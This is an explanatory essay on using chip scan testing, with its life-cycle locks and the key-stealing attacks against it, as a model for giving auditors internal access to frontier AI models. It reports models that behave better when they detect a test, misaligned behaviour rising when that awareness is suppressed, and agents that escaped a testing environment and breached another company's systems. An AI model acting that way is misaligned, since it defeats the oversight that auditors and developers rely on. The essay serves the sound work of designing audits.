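# Chip Scan Testing as a Model for Giving Accredited Auditors Access to the Internals of Frontier AI Models

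## The question and the terms it needs

In an AI audit, people from outside a company test its model for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies, and check the company's claims about it. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How much of a model those auditors should get to see is a separate and contested question.

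Most audits of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) have examined only the text a model produces. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave better in the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a text-only audit can miss it because a model's written reasoning may not show it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5% in the internal computations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, against 0.8% in the written reasoning.

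Letting auditors look inside a model risks leaking it, because a model is a very large file of numbers and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the result as an impasse in which evaluators need access to the internal computations to find things like suppressed capabilities, but developers refuse because they fear exposing their trade secrets.

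Chip designers face a similar conflict, and they build in a test mode that links a chip's one-bit storage elements, called flip-flops, into a long chain through which a tester can read and set the chip's internal state. They then try to make that mode unusable before the chip reaches customers, since a thief could read secrets through the same chain. Could the developers of frontier models do likewise, and build in a view of the internals that opens for accredited auditors and stays shut for everyone else? (An accredited auditor is an outside evaluator whose competence and independence a recognised body has confirmed.)

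### What a language model is made of

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights store what it has learned. They are numbers that training adjusts gradually and that stay fixed while people use the model. Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, has about 70 billion weights arranged in 80 successive layers. Frontier developers keep such details private, but their models have much the same general design.

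Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one (8,192 numbers per token in Llama 3 70B). These lists then pass through the layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how the position after "is" comes to hold something about France. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list they received, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

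h_next = h + a + m

where h is the list that enters the layer, a the contribution from attention and m the contribution from the feed-forward step. Engineers call the running total h the residual stream. All of these intermediate numbers are activations. They differ for every prompt, whereas the weights are the same for all.

After the last layer the model turns the final list into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores z into probabilities:

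p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If " Paris" has by far the highest score, it gets most of the probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

A researcher with the right tool can watch the prediction form layer by layer. *LM-Debugger* (2022) presents one for open models. For every layer, the tool shows the top-ranked tokens in the prediction before and after the feed-forward step, along with the ten contributions that changed the prediction most. The user can also alter a contribution and see what the model writes instead.

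The remaining part is gradients, which measure how much a chosen quantity would change if one of the numbers it depends on changed slightly. In training, the quantity is the model's error and the numbers are the weights, so the training software uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust each weight. An auditor can use the same calculation to find, for instance, which changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a forbidden answer.

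A model's activations are the natural counterpart of a chip's internal state, because the values in a chip's flip-flops also change from moment to moment. The weights are more like a secret key stored in the chip, which a thief would want to steal. But it is hard to give auditors the activations while protecting the weights, partly because the activations amount to so much data. Llama 3 70B computes about 655,000 activations per token, counting only the residual stream between layers. At two bytes each, the activations from a hundred replies of a thousand tokens would take up roughly as much space as the complete weights. A cap on outgoing data tight enough to stop someone from copying the weights would therefore also stop an auditor from taking out raw activations in any quantity.

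### Kinds of access

The usual names for degrees of access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) brought them into the debate about auditing AI.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs. The outputs may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, used this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating developers let METR query their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought.

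Grey-box access adds some internal signals. A common one is the log-probability, the logarithm of p(i) above. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator with log-probabilities can feed in the answer and calculate its probability in one pass by adding up the values for its tokens, though each paraphrase must be summed separately.

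White-box access to a model means full use of its internals (weights, activations and gradients) and the ability to train it further. Anthropic has this access to its own models and used it to suppress the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, some forms of misaligned behaviour then became more frequent. Changing activations in this way while the model runs is called steering. It is usually done with a hook, a piece of code that copies or alters the activations at a chosen layer.

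Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model, but only indirectly, and cannot copy the weights. This is the arrangement closest to a chip's test port, which lets the tester see the state of the circuit without getting a copy of the design.

Papers differ on what grey-box access includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count viewing activations and some further training of the model as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues reserve further training, and the detailed study of internal mechanisms, for de facto white-box access and above. If an audit report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditor was able to train the model further.

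Access to documents and staff is a separate kind of access. Casper and colleagues call the documentary part outside-the-box access, which includes source code, training data and internal test results. The developers also gave METR some of this access, in the form of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The fullest version is the embedded assessment, which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. For example, the non-profit Transluce has agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

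Working inside the company may not give an evaluator the deepest access to the model. An evaluator can interview the engineers and read the source code without ever seeing an activation. METR's exercise, for example, combined black-box access to the models with a good deal of confidential information.

### Who the evaluators are and what they have seen

External evaluators include government bodies, non-profits such as METR and Transluce, and firms. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer may use all three kinds of evaluator on one model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the outside assessors of its o3 model as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (a specialist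 in AI deception) and the security firm Pattern Labs. OpenAI had given the assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

Early access to a model is still access from the outside. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a settled academic view that deeper access permits more scrutiny. It also notes a gap between the secure audit facilities that are possible and those that exist.

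Outside investigators still had limited access after a serious incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working in OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

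In November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that specialises in interpreting what happens inside models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Goodfire, whose stated task is to analyse model internals, has the clearest route to them, but its job least resembles an audit. By OpenAI's own description, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

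### The comparison with chips, taken apart

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between audit access to AI models and scan chains, the flip-flops linked together in a chip's test mode. Writers on auditing have used other analogies. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or modifying its source code, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points to on-site inspection in nuclear power.

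Research on chip security has identified scan chains as a way to steal neural networks. *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) considered small devices that run a neural network on a chip, and showed that rough access through the scan chain to the outputs of certain layers, known as activations, is enough to steal the model. This does not prove that the same attack would work on a frontier model, which is vastly larger, but it illustrates the developers' fear that someone allowed to see activations could use them to steal the weights.

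The comparison therefore draws on two separate literatures, one on testing and attacking chips and one on outside access to AI models. It covers only access, not how to interpret what is read. A chip tester knows from the design what values should come out of the chain, so any other value means the chip is faulty, but an auditor who reads a model's activations has no correct values to compare them with. Four claims have to hold for the chip practice to serve as a guide to access.

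1. Developers can expose the internals through a built-in interface. Software that reads internal states from a running model exists, and *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a library for the purpose. An interface for outsiders whom the developer does not fully trust is harder. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes one and judges the secure hardware beneath it ready for production, but the layer that would give auditors their signals is still a design that someone has to build and test.

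2. Developers can close the interface in deployment. For a chip, the simplest method is to leave the scan chain unconnected when packaging the circuit, according to *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022). A model on a developer's servers has no package, and an operator who has switched a piece of software off can switch it on again. Developers may also want the readings for themselves. The observability paper lists live monitoring and faster text generation among the uses of internal states, and both need the states while the model is serving customers.

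3. What the auditor tests is what ships. A chip tester handles the very piece of silicon that a customer will buy. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much in the last weeks before release that the version in the evaluators' hands differs materially from the one that comes out. Users, besides, reach a deployed model, wrapped in filters, instructions and other software that an auditor may not have had.

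4. Only authorised people can use the interface. This covers thieves, and it also covers the auditors. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The developer needs watching as well, because whoever operates the interface can narrow it, and the investigators at OpenAI's offices never got to query the model they most needed.

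## How scan testing reads and sets a chip's internal state

A tester in a chip factory starts with something like black-box access. It connects to the chip's pins, the metal contacts that carry signals in and out, and looks for manufacturing defects such as a broken wire. This is manageable if the circuit has no memory. Such a circuit is called combinational, and its outputs depend only on its present inputs. It consists only of logic gates, each of which computes a simple function of its input bits (an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1). Breuer and Carlan pointed out in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (1982) that a tester can try every combination of inputs if the circuit has no more than about 32 of them.

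Flip-flops make a chip's outputs depend on its history as well as its current inputs, because each one keeps a bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. The textbook section *Scan Test* gives the example of a 32-bit counter with a carry signal that should appear when the count reaches its end. To check the carry from the pins, a tester has to reset the counter and clock it 2^32 times, or about 4.3 billion. At a million ticks a second, testing this one small part of the chip takes over an hour and costs roughly $1,000 in tester time.

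Williams and Angell (1973), in *Enhancing Testability of Large-Scale Integrated Circuits via Test Points and Additional Logic*, attribute the difficulty of testing to "setting and checking the state of the system". Controllability is how easily a tester can set a chosen point inside the circuit to 0 or 1, and observability is how easily the tester can determine its value from an output pin. A test needs both. To learn whether a wire deep in the chip is stuck at 0, the tester must first make the circuit put a 1 on that wire, then make the rest of the circuit pass the result to a pin.

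Breuer and Carlan describe an early program from Bell Laboratories that gives every input pin a controllability of 1 and every output pin an observability of 1, then lowers the scores as the signal path runs through more components. Points with scores near zero were good places to attach an extra test connection. But each direct connection uses a pin, and a chip has few spare pins.

### A selector in front of every flip-flop

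Scan design reaches all the flip-flops through a few pins. As NASA explains in its guide to custom chips for spacecraft, the designer puts a multiplexer, a two-way selector, in front of each flip-flop. One input carries ordinary data from the chip's logic, and the other carries the output of the previous flip-flop in the chain. A single control signal sets all the multiplexers at once.

In normal mode, the selectors pass the ordinary data, and the chip works as if the chain were not there. In test mode, they connect each flip-flop to its neighbour, and every bit moves one place along the chain at each clock tick. The first flip-flop takes its bit from an input pin, and the last one delivers its bit to an output pin. After n ticks, a tester has filled a chain of n flip-flops with any chosen values and read the old contents from the output pin.

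A test then goes as follows:

1. The tester switches the chip to test mode and shifts in a pattern of bits.
2. It switches the chip to normal mode and sets the ordinary input pins.
3. It waits for the logic to settle, checks the ordinary output pins and gives the clock one tick. The flip-flops capture whatever the logic has computed from the pattern.
4. It switches back to test mode, shifts the captured bits out and compares them with the values that a good chip would give.

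During step 4, the next pattern can go in behind the bits coming out (Tahoori, 2016, lecture in *TDS II*). This nearly halves the time.

Because the tester can write to and read from every flip-flop, each one serves as an extra input and output for the logic around it. The tester can therefore check the combinational logic between the flip-flops one clock tick at a time, which is easier than the hard problem of testing a circuit with memory.

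### A chain of four

For example, suppose a circuit has four flip-flops, Q1 to Q4, chained in that order. In normal mode, Q4 captures the AND of Q1 and Q2, and the other three keep their values. The tester wants to check the AND gate.

The tester loads the pattern 1100, so Q1 and Q2 hold 1 while Q3 and Q4 hold 0. The bits go in back to front because the first one in travels furthest. The tester then switches the chip to normal mode and clocks it once. Both inputs of the gate are 1, so a good gate outputs 1, Q4 captures it, and the tester reads out 1101. If the gate's output is stuck at 0, Q4 captures 0 and the tester reads out 1100.

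The pattern 0100 would not have exposed this defect. A good gate also outputs 0 there, and the two chips would give the same reading. That pattern is useful for the opposite defect, an output stuck at 1. Three patterns are enough to catch every case in which one of the gate's three wires is stuck:

| Loaded | Good chip | Faulty chip | Defects this pattern catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1101 | 1100 | Either input, or the output, stuck at 0 |
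| 0100 | 0100 | 0101 | First input, or the output, stuck at 1 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 1001 | Second input, or the output, stuck at 1 |

A reading of 1100 in the first row shows that one of the three wires is faulty, but not which one. That is enough to sort good chips from bad ones.

### The cost in time and silicon

With n flip-flops in the chain and p patterns, the test takes

(n + 1)p + n

clock cycles. Each pattern needs n cycles to shift in and one to capture, and the last result needs another n cycles to come out with nothing behind it. The three patterns above take 5 × 3 + 4 = 19 cycles.

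For a chain of 10,000 flip-flops and 1,000 patterns, the formula gives 10,001 × 1,000 + 10,000 = 10,011,000 cycles. Nearly all of these are for shifting, and only 1,000 go to the computations that the tester wants to check. The designer can shorten the test by splitting the flip-flops into 100 chains of 100 that all shift at once. Then n falls to 100 and the test takes 101 × 1,000 + 100 = 101,100 cycles, about a hundredth as many. The longest chain sets the test time (Agrawal and Bushnell, 2001, *Design for Testability (DFT)*), so making some chains much shorter than others gains little.

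The scan chains themselves may be broken, so the tester has to check them before using their output. Agrawal and Bushnell's lecture describes the usual check, which shifts the sequence 00110011… through the chain in test mode. This makes every flip-flop hold a 0, hold a 1, and change in both directions. The check adds n + 4 cycles for a chain of n flip-flops.

A hundred chains would need a hundred input pins and a hundred output pins, so the shortage of pins would return. Test compression avoids this. A typical pattern needs particular values in only a few per cent of the flip-flops, and the rest can hold anything, so a small circuit on the chip can expand a short stream of bits from a few pins into complete patterns for many short chains. A second circuit condenses the results before they leave the chip. Because the tester receives these condensed results instead of every bit of the internal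 state, engineers have to design the second circuit carefully if they also want to locate defects.

Agrawal and Bushnell show the trade-off on a benchmark circuit called S5378, which has 2,781 gates and 179 flip-flops. Without scan, software took 5,533 seconds to generate tests that detected 70.0% of the faults on its list. With scan, it took 5 seconds and the tests detected 99.1%. However, scan lengthened the test from 414 clock cycles to 105,662.

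The selectors also take up room, and ordinary data passes through them even when nobody is testing. Agrawal and Bushnell estimate that the overhead is usually about 10% of the chip's area and 5% of its speed. Where that is too much, a designer can use partial scan, which chains only some of the flip-flops. The software must then find tests for the rest that work through sequences of clock ticks, which is harder.

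Shifting the contents out normally destroys the chip's state. This doesn't matter in a factory, but an engineer diagnosing a fault in a running system may want to read the state and then let the system continue. *Scan Test* describes a non-destructive readout for this purpose, during which the flip-flops' outputs stay intact.

### Where the patterns come from

Engineers cannot test for every physical defect a chip might have, so they use a fault model, a simplified description of what defects do to a circuit. The classic one is the stuck-at model, in which a single wire is permanently 0 or permanently 1, whatever signal the circuit sends it. A circuit with a thousand wires has two thousand such faults, less any duplicates, which is few enough for a computer to work through.

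Software finds the test patterns through a process called automatic test pattern generation. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the task with a function I_f(x), which equals 1 if at least one output bit of the circuit with fault f differs from that of the sound circuit when both receive the pattern x, and 0 otherwise. The software looks for an x with I_f(x) = 1. This pattern must give the wire the opposite of its stuck value in the sound circuit, and set the rest of the circuit so that the difference reaches a point the tester can read, which with scan can be any flip-flop.

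For some faults no such x exists. Breuer and Carlan give the example of a gate that designers add only to suppress a momentary glitch. If its output sticks at 0, the circuit's logical behaviour stays the same, so no pattern of this kind can reveal the defect.

For other faults, a test is hard to find or hard to combine with other tests. Li and colleagues report that on one benchmark, part of an AI accelerator design, 71.8% of the patterns were used to catch the last 1% of faults. Their method uses gradients, as in machine learning. It replaces each bit of the pattern with a probability of being 1, then adjusts the probabilities to make detection more likely. An exact check on sampled patterns guards against apparent successes that would fail on a real circuit. The method needed 27.3% fewer patterns on average than a leading commercial tool.

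A chip can pass all of these tests and still do the wrong thing, because the software derives the test patterns from the circuit's structure without regard to its purpose. NASA's guide gives the example of a counter. The tests can confirm that the counter's registers are wired correctly, but not whether the designer made it overflow at the right number. Someone has to write separate functional tests to check that.

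The fault model also represents real defects poorly. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips in a million prove defective over their lifetime despite passing the factory's tests, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. Some of those chips were probably sound when they left the factory, since 29% of the suspect chips that Google sent back for analysis failed tests they had once passed. But another 28% had defects that the vendor's existing tests could not detect, and the vendor could write new tests for only some of them.

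Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate". They also see inadequacies in the models test engineers use for signals that change too slowly and for defects inside individual gates, at least at the voltages, temperatures and speeds factories now use for testing. Scan testing catches many bad chips partly by luck, when a pattern meant for one fault exposes a different defect. They cite an estimate that, for one broad class of defects, such lucky catches account for more than 90% of the bad chips detected. A coverage of 99.1% means that the test detects 99.1% of the faults on the list, but the share of real defects it detects may be quite different. Mitra and colleagues still want more scan testing, with better patterns and conditions, because it is the approach whose thoroughness engineers can measure against a stated standard.

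Some of that testing now happens after the sale. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of a scheme in which a chip fetches stored patterns and expected responses from external memory and uses them to test some of its own components. In one version, the rest of the chip keeps working during the test. These chips need working scan chains for as long as they are in service, which complicates the idea of permanently closing test mode before a chip leaves the factory.

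### From mainframes to the JTAG port

Scan testing predates its use in the microchip industry. IBM's System/360 Model 50, a 1960s mainframe, had scan hardware for finding its own faults, and the *System 360 Model 50 2050 Processing Unit Field Engineering Maintenance Manual* (1971) lists fault-locating tests that a technician could load from tape or disk. Breuer and Carlan credit Williams and Angell's 1973 paper with the first complete description of the method. The Japanese company NEC introduced its own version, scan path, in 1975.

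The best-known early form is IBM's level-sensitive scan design. *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977) presents it as a combination of two nearly independent ideas. The first is that all storage elements, other than memory arrays, can also work as shift registers. The second is that the circuit should work correctly whatever the delays in its wires and gates. If the clock signal reaches one flip-flop in a chain a little late, a bit can move two places in a single tick. IBM's design prevents this by building each storage cell from a pair of latches (simpler one-bit stores) and driving them with separate clock signals that are never on at the same time. The first latch takes in the new bit while the second still holds the old one, so no bit can move two places at once.

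In 1982, Breuer and Carlan thought slow shifting would limit IBM's method to designs with at most a few hundred memory elements. By 2001, Agrawal and Bushnell were using a circuit with 2,000 scan flip-flops as a classroom example, and parallel chains and compression have since made slow shifting much less of a problem.

Each manufacturer still had its own way of connecting a tester. The Joint Test Action Group (JTAG), a consortium, designed a common connection, which the engineers' professional body IEEE adopted as a standard (IEEE, 1990). The port has four required pins. One carries data in, one carries data out, one supplies a test clock and one selects what the port does. An optional fifth pin resets the port. A small controller on the chip interprets the signals and moves the data accordingly.

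The standard was originally designed to test circuit boards, because chips had become so small and tightly packed that engineers could no longer easily touch the connections between them with a probe. In boundary scan, the designer places a scan cell beside each of the chip's ordinary pins and links these cells into a chain around its edge. To check a connection between two chips, the tester loads a 1 into the cell at one end of the wire and reads the cell at the other. NASA's guide estimates that the extra circuitry takes up about 8% of a 10,000-gate chip.

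The same port can also give access to the flip-flops inside the chip. According to *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, designers typically connect the internal scan chain to a five-pin JTAG interface, which is equally convenient for repair technicians and for anyone who wants to extract the chip's secrets. The last full version of the JTAG standard (IEEE, 2013) became formally inactive in March 2024, under a rule for standards that go ten years without revision. A revision project approved in 2022, IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*, is still open. Its stated scope goes well beyond circuit boards and includes "observing, modifying, or loading data inside an integrated circuit".

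### What the method depends on

Scan testing works because the state it exposes is finite and known. The design software records the order of the chain and passes it to the program that writes the test, so an engineer can trace any output bit to a particular flip-flop with a particular function. A chain of 10,000 flip-flops has 2^10,000 possible states, which is too many to try, so the tester works through a list of modelled faults that is short enough to finish. For S5378, the list had 4,603 entries.

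Writing a chip's state matters as much as reading it. A tester that could only read the flip-flops of the 32-bit counter would have to wait 4.3 billion cycles, or over an hour, for the count to reach its end. A tester that can also write to them can set the counter to its last value by shifting in 32 ones, then capture the carry on the next tick, for a total of 33 cycles. Writing also lets the tester put the circuit into states that it would seldom or never reach in ordinary use, where a defect might otherwise go unnoticed.

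Finally, a computer works out the correct result of every test in advance by simulating the design. This is practical largely because each basic scan test lasts only one tick of normal operation. Mitra and colleagues write that when engineers instead run long, realistic workloads on a suspect chip, they can see it produce a wrong result and spend months failing to find where the error began. Simulation is orders of magnitude slower than the chip, so computing the correct internal values for all but the shortest workloads is close to impossible.

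## How chip test access leaks secrets and how it is closed

The chip in a bank card calculates with a secret key that should never leave the chip. But the factory has to test the chip, usually through a scan chain that lets a tester read and write its flip-flops. Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers* reports on a 2004 panel where the test specialist Erik Jan Marinissen called the needs of testing "in complete contradiction to security requirements". He still thought engineers could resolve the conflict by controlling when in a chip's life the test features work. Another panellist, Ramesh Karri, who had just helped to show how to extract a key, was far more pessimistic.

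### Why internal state gives a key away

A cipher uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one. A good cipher protects the key even from someone who has chosen many plaintexts and seen the results, largely through repetition. With a 128-bit key, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), today's standard cipher, puts each 128-bit block of a message through ten rounds of substitution and mixing, because one round alone would be easy to undo.

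The chip has to store the result of each round, usually in flip-flops. Anyone who can stop the chip after the first round and shift out their contents has to undo only one round instead of ten.

Suppose, in a simplified case, that a chip compares a four-bit input with a four-bit key, bit by bit, and stores a 1 wherever the two differ. If the input is 0110 and the flip-flops then hold 1100, the key must differ from the input in its first two bits and match it in the last two, so the key is 1010. This works without reading the flip-flops that hold the key itself, so leaving those off the chain is not enough. In a chip that only encrypts, almost all the other flip-flops may hold something that depends on the key.

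In *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations*, Yang, Wu and Karri (2004) demonstrated the problem on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an older cipher with a 56-bit key. They assumed the attacker did not know the order of the flip-flops in the chain. After working out which positions mattered, they needed only three chosen plaintexts to recover the first-round key, which contains 48 of the 56 secret bits. An attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities.

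DES was already weak enough for a determined attacker to try every key, so the result for AES mattered more. A year later, Yang, Wu and Karri showed in *Secure Scan* that an attacker would need 544 plaintexts on average to recover an AES key. Trying every key could take 2^128 attempts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Their analysis assumes that the attacker has the chip, chooses the plaintexts, switches freely between normal and test mode, and can return the chip to the same starting state each time. The attacker also knows the general layout of the AES circuit but not the order of the chain. The figures come from analysis and software simulation, not from an attack on a product. In a larger system, the circuits around the AES block would make the attack harder, but the three engineers did not think this would prevent it.

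People had already used a cruder attack on real products. Yang and colleagues report that attackers could read the decryption keys of several types of satellite television receiver through the JTAG port, the standard test connection. With such a key, users could watch channels they had not paid for.

### Cutting the connection

A manufacturer can leave the scan chain unconnected in the package or cut it off by blowing a fuse, a tiny link on the chip that nobody can restore by ordinary means. However, *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* points out that an attacker can break the package open, and that fuses, protection bits and passwords can all fail against someone with enough time and physical access to the chip. In their patent *Invisible Scan Architecture for Secure Testing of Digital Designs*, Bhunia, Gaikwad and colleagues (2024) note that manufacturers traditionally disable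 scan in the field, but an attacker who finds the signal that enables it may be able to turn it back on.

Even when disconnecting the chain works, engineers can no longer use the same port to develop software for the chip or to find faults in the field.

IBM tried a compromise in a cryptographic processor for its S/390 mainframes. According to Yang and colleagues, the designers put the flip-flops that held secrets on a special chain that only the manufacturer could reach, and customers kept access to the rest. This suits a large chip with a small secret part. In a dedicated encryption chip, nearly every flip-flop would have to go on the special chain, leaving customers little to examine.

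### Taking the key away before the test

A designer can also leave the scan chain working but make sure it holds no secrets when it is read. One way is to reset the flip-flops whenever the chip switches between ordinary operation and testing, so that an attacker cannot run an encryption, switch to testing and read the data left in them.

This defence assumes that the chip computes key-dependent values only outside a test. But a scan test includes clock ticks in which the chip's logic runs normally, and the defence has to allow those or no test could run. Researchers later recovered AES keys without leaving the test session, so they never triggered the reset. They also recovered keys from designs with test compression, which condenses the results.

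Yang and colleagues had proposed a more thorough separation, which they called a mirror key register. While scan is available, this register holds a dummy key that the tester has shifted in, and the real key stays disconnected from the encryption circuit. When the chip enters its secure mode, it loads the real key and disables scan. It can leave secure mode only by being switched off, which erases the intermediate results. On an AES circuit of 31,234 gates, the defence added 412 gates, or 1.3%. Across four designs, the extra area ranged from 0.15% to 1.64%.

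The protection depends on a few control signals, which an attacker might disturb by inducing faults, so the three engineers suggest duplicating the barriers between the scan chain and the outside pins. The protection also prevents an engineer from using scan to examine the chip while it is working with its real key.

Testers can use a dummy key to check whether a chip's encryption circuit works, because the real key is small and separate from the circuit. An AI developer cannot substitute dummy weights in the same way, because the weights are both the secret and what the auditor wants to examine.

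### Demanding a key, or scrambling the data

Another approach is to keep the test port and restrict who can make sense of it. In the design that Bhunia and colleagues patented, a chip powers up in a non-working state and enters test mode only after it receives a secret sequence of inputs. Flip-flops then join the scan chain on demand, in an order that can differ between chips or even between tests. The design needs extra flip-flops to control the process, many more connections among the existing ones, and enough ordinary pins to carry the test data. The patent offers no evidence of how well the design would resist attack.

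Someone must also hold the test key, and if all chips of one type share a key, any test engineer who knows it can read the internals of any of them. The chip must also store something to check the key against, which a well-equipped attacker may be able to read. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Defense-in-Depth*, argue that a factory with microprobes, electron microscopes and laser scanning equipment should be more than capable of extracting keys from memory that designers assume is tamper-proof. They recommend several independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still has to break through the next.

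Scrambling leaves the port open to everyone but transforms the data that passes through it. Extra logic between the flip-flops inverts some bits, or changes their order, according to a secret key. The designer works out a good chip's scrambled response in advance and sends the scrambled patterns to an outside test company. That company can sort good chips from bad without knowing what the bits mean.

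This arrangement would be very attractive for audits, because the outsider does useful work on internal data without being able to understand it. But the scrambling can be broken. *ScanSAT* (Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered the key in every case tried, both from schemes with a fixed key and from schemes that change the key periodically. It rewrites a transformation spread over many clock ticks as an equivalent one-tick circuit, which can then be attacked with solvers that handle one tick of logic at a time. Designers had assumed that such solvers could not break these schemes.

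Logic locking adds gates that make a chip compute wrongly unless it holds a secret key, so that a dishonest factory cannot sell working copies. To protect this technique, other designers closed the chain's output whenever the real key was on the chip. Limaye, Sengupta and colleagues (2019), in *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?*, still recovered about 95% of the key bits on average from benchmark circuits protected this way. The designers had assumed that closing the chain's output was enough, but an attacker could still shift data in and see results on the chip's ordinary pins.

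Limaye and colleagues proposed a repair that stops all shifting while the real key is present. It took up about 1.65% of the chip's area, compared with 5.15% for the defence they had broken. Within a year, Kamali, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *On Designing Secure and Robust Scan Chain for Protecting Obfuscated Logic*, found a flaw in the repair. It relied on a small circuit to detect every change in the test signal, but in simulation a pulse could be too short for the circuit to detect. The repair also made testers reload the key for each pattern in one kind of test, which slowed testing considerably. Kamali and colleagues blame both leaks on earlier designers unnecessarily putting key bits and ordinary bits on the same chain. Their own design puts the key on a separate chain with no output.

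These researchers assume an attacker who has both a working chip and a complete diagram of its circuit. Such an attacker is plausible because chip companies hand their designs to outside factories, and an insider there could buy a finished chip on the open market. The researchers test their methods on benchmark circuits, not commercial products. In the blocked-output case, each remaining channel looked harmless to the designers on its own, but a combination of them leaked the key.

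### Letting only a verdict out

A stricter option is for the chip itself to compare the captured bits with the expected ones and report only whether they match. With built-in self-test, circuits on the chip also generate the test patterns, so the chip needs no visible scan chain. The in-service tests that Mitra and colleagues describe also compare results on the chip.

How much a pass-or-fail verdict leaks depends on how many bits it covers. Suppose an attacker trying to learn 128 bits of internal state can submit guesses as the "expected" response. If the chip compares all 128 bits at once, a wrong guess rules out only one of 2^128 possibilities. But if the attacker can choose a single bit to compare, each verdict reveals that bit, and 128 tests reveal them all. The designer therefore has to fix the number of bits compared as well as limit the output to pass or fail.

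Yang and colleagues consider built-in self-test more secure than scan, but note that it needs more circuitry and catches fewer faults. Its pass-or-fail result is also little help with diagnosis, because it does not show where a chip has failed. The method requires a known correct answer, which an auditor of a language model does not have.

### Life-cycle states

In 2004, Marinissen hoped that controlling a chip's life cycle would keep test features away from live secrets. OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, has published a detailed scheme of this kind. In its *Device Life Cycle*, a chip is always in one of a few states, and the state determines which functions the hardware enables. The chip records its state in one-time programmable memory, where changes are permanent, so a chip that has moved from state A to state B can never return to A, though it may be able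 to go on to C.

| State | Scan testing | Processor debugging | Runs software | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | No | No | No | The chip as first made |
| TEST_LOCKED | No | No | No | Protection in transit between sites |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Yes | Yes | Yes | Factory testing |
| DEV | No | Yes | Yes | Software development |
| PROD | No | No | Yes | Ordinary use, with later diagnosis possible |
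| PROD_END | No | No | Yes | Ordinary use, with no way to reopen the chip |
| RMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Diagnosis of a returned chip |
| SCRAP | No | No | No | End of life |

According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the controller makes most moves between states only after it receives a valid token, which is a secret value. One token, the same for all devices, takes a chip from RAW into testing. Another takes it out of testing and into development or production. Anyone who can issue the right command can send a chip to SCRAP without a token, because that state exposes nothing. If damage or an attack leaves the memory with a combination of bits that matches no legitimate state, the chip disables everything.

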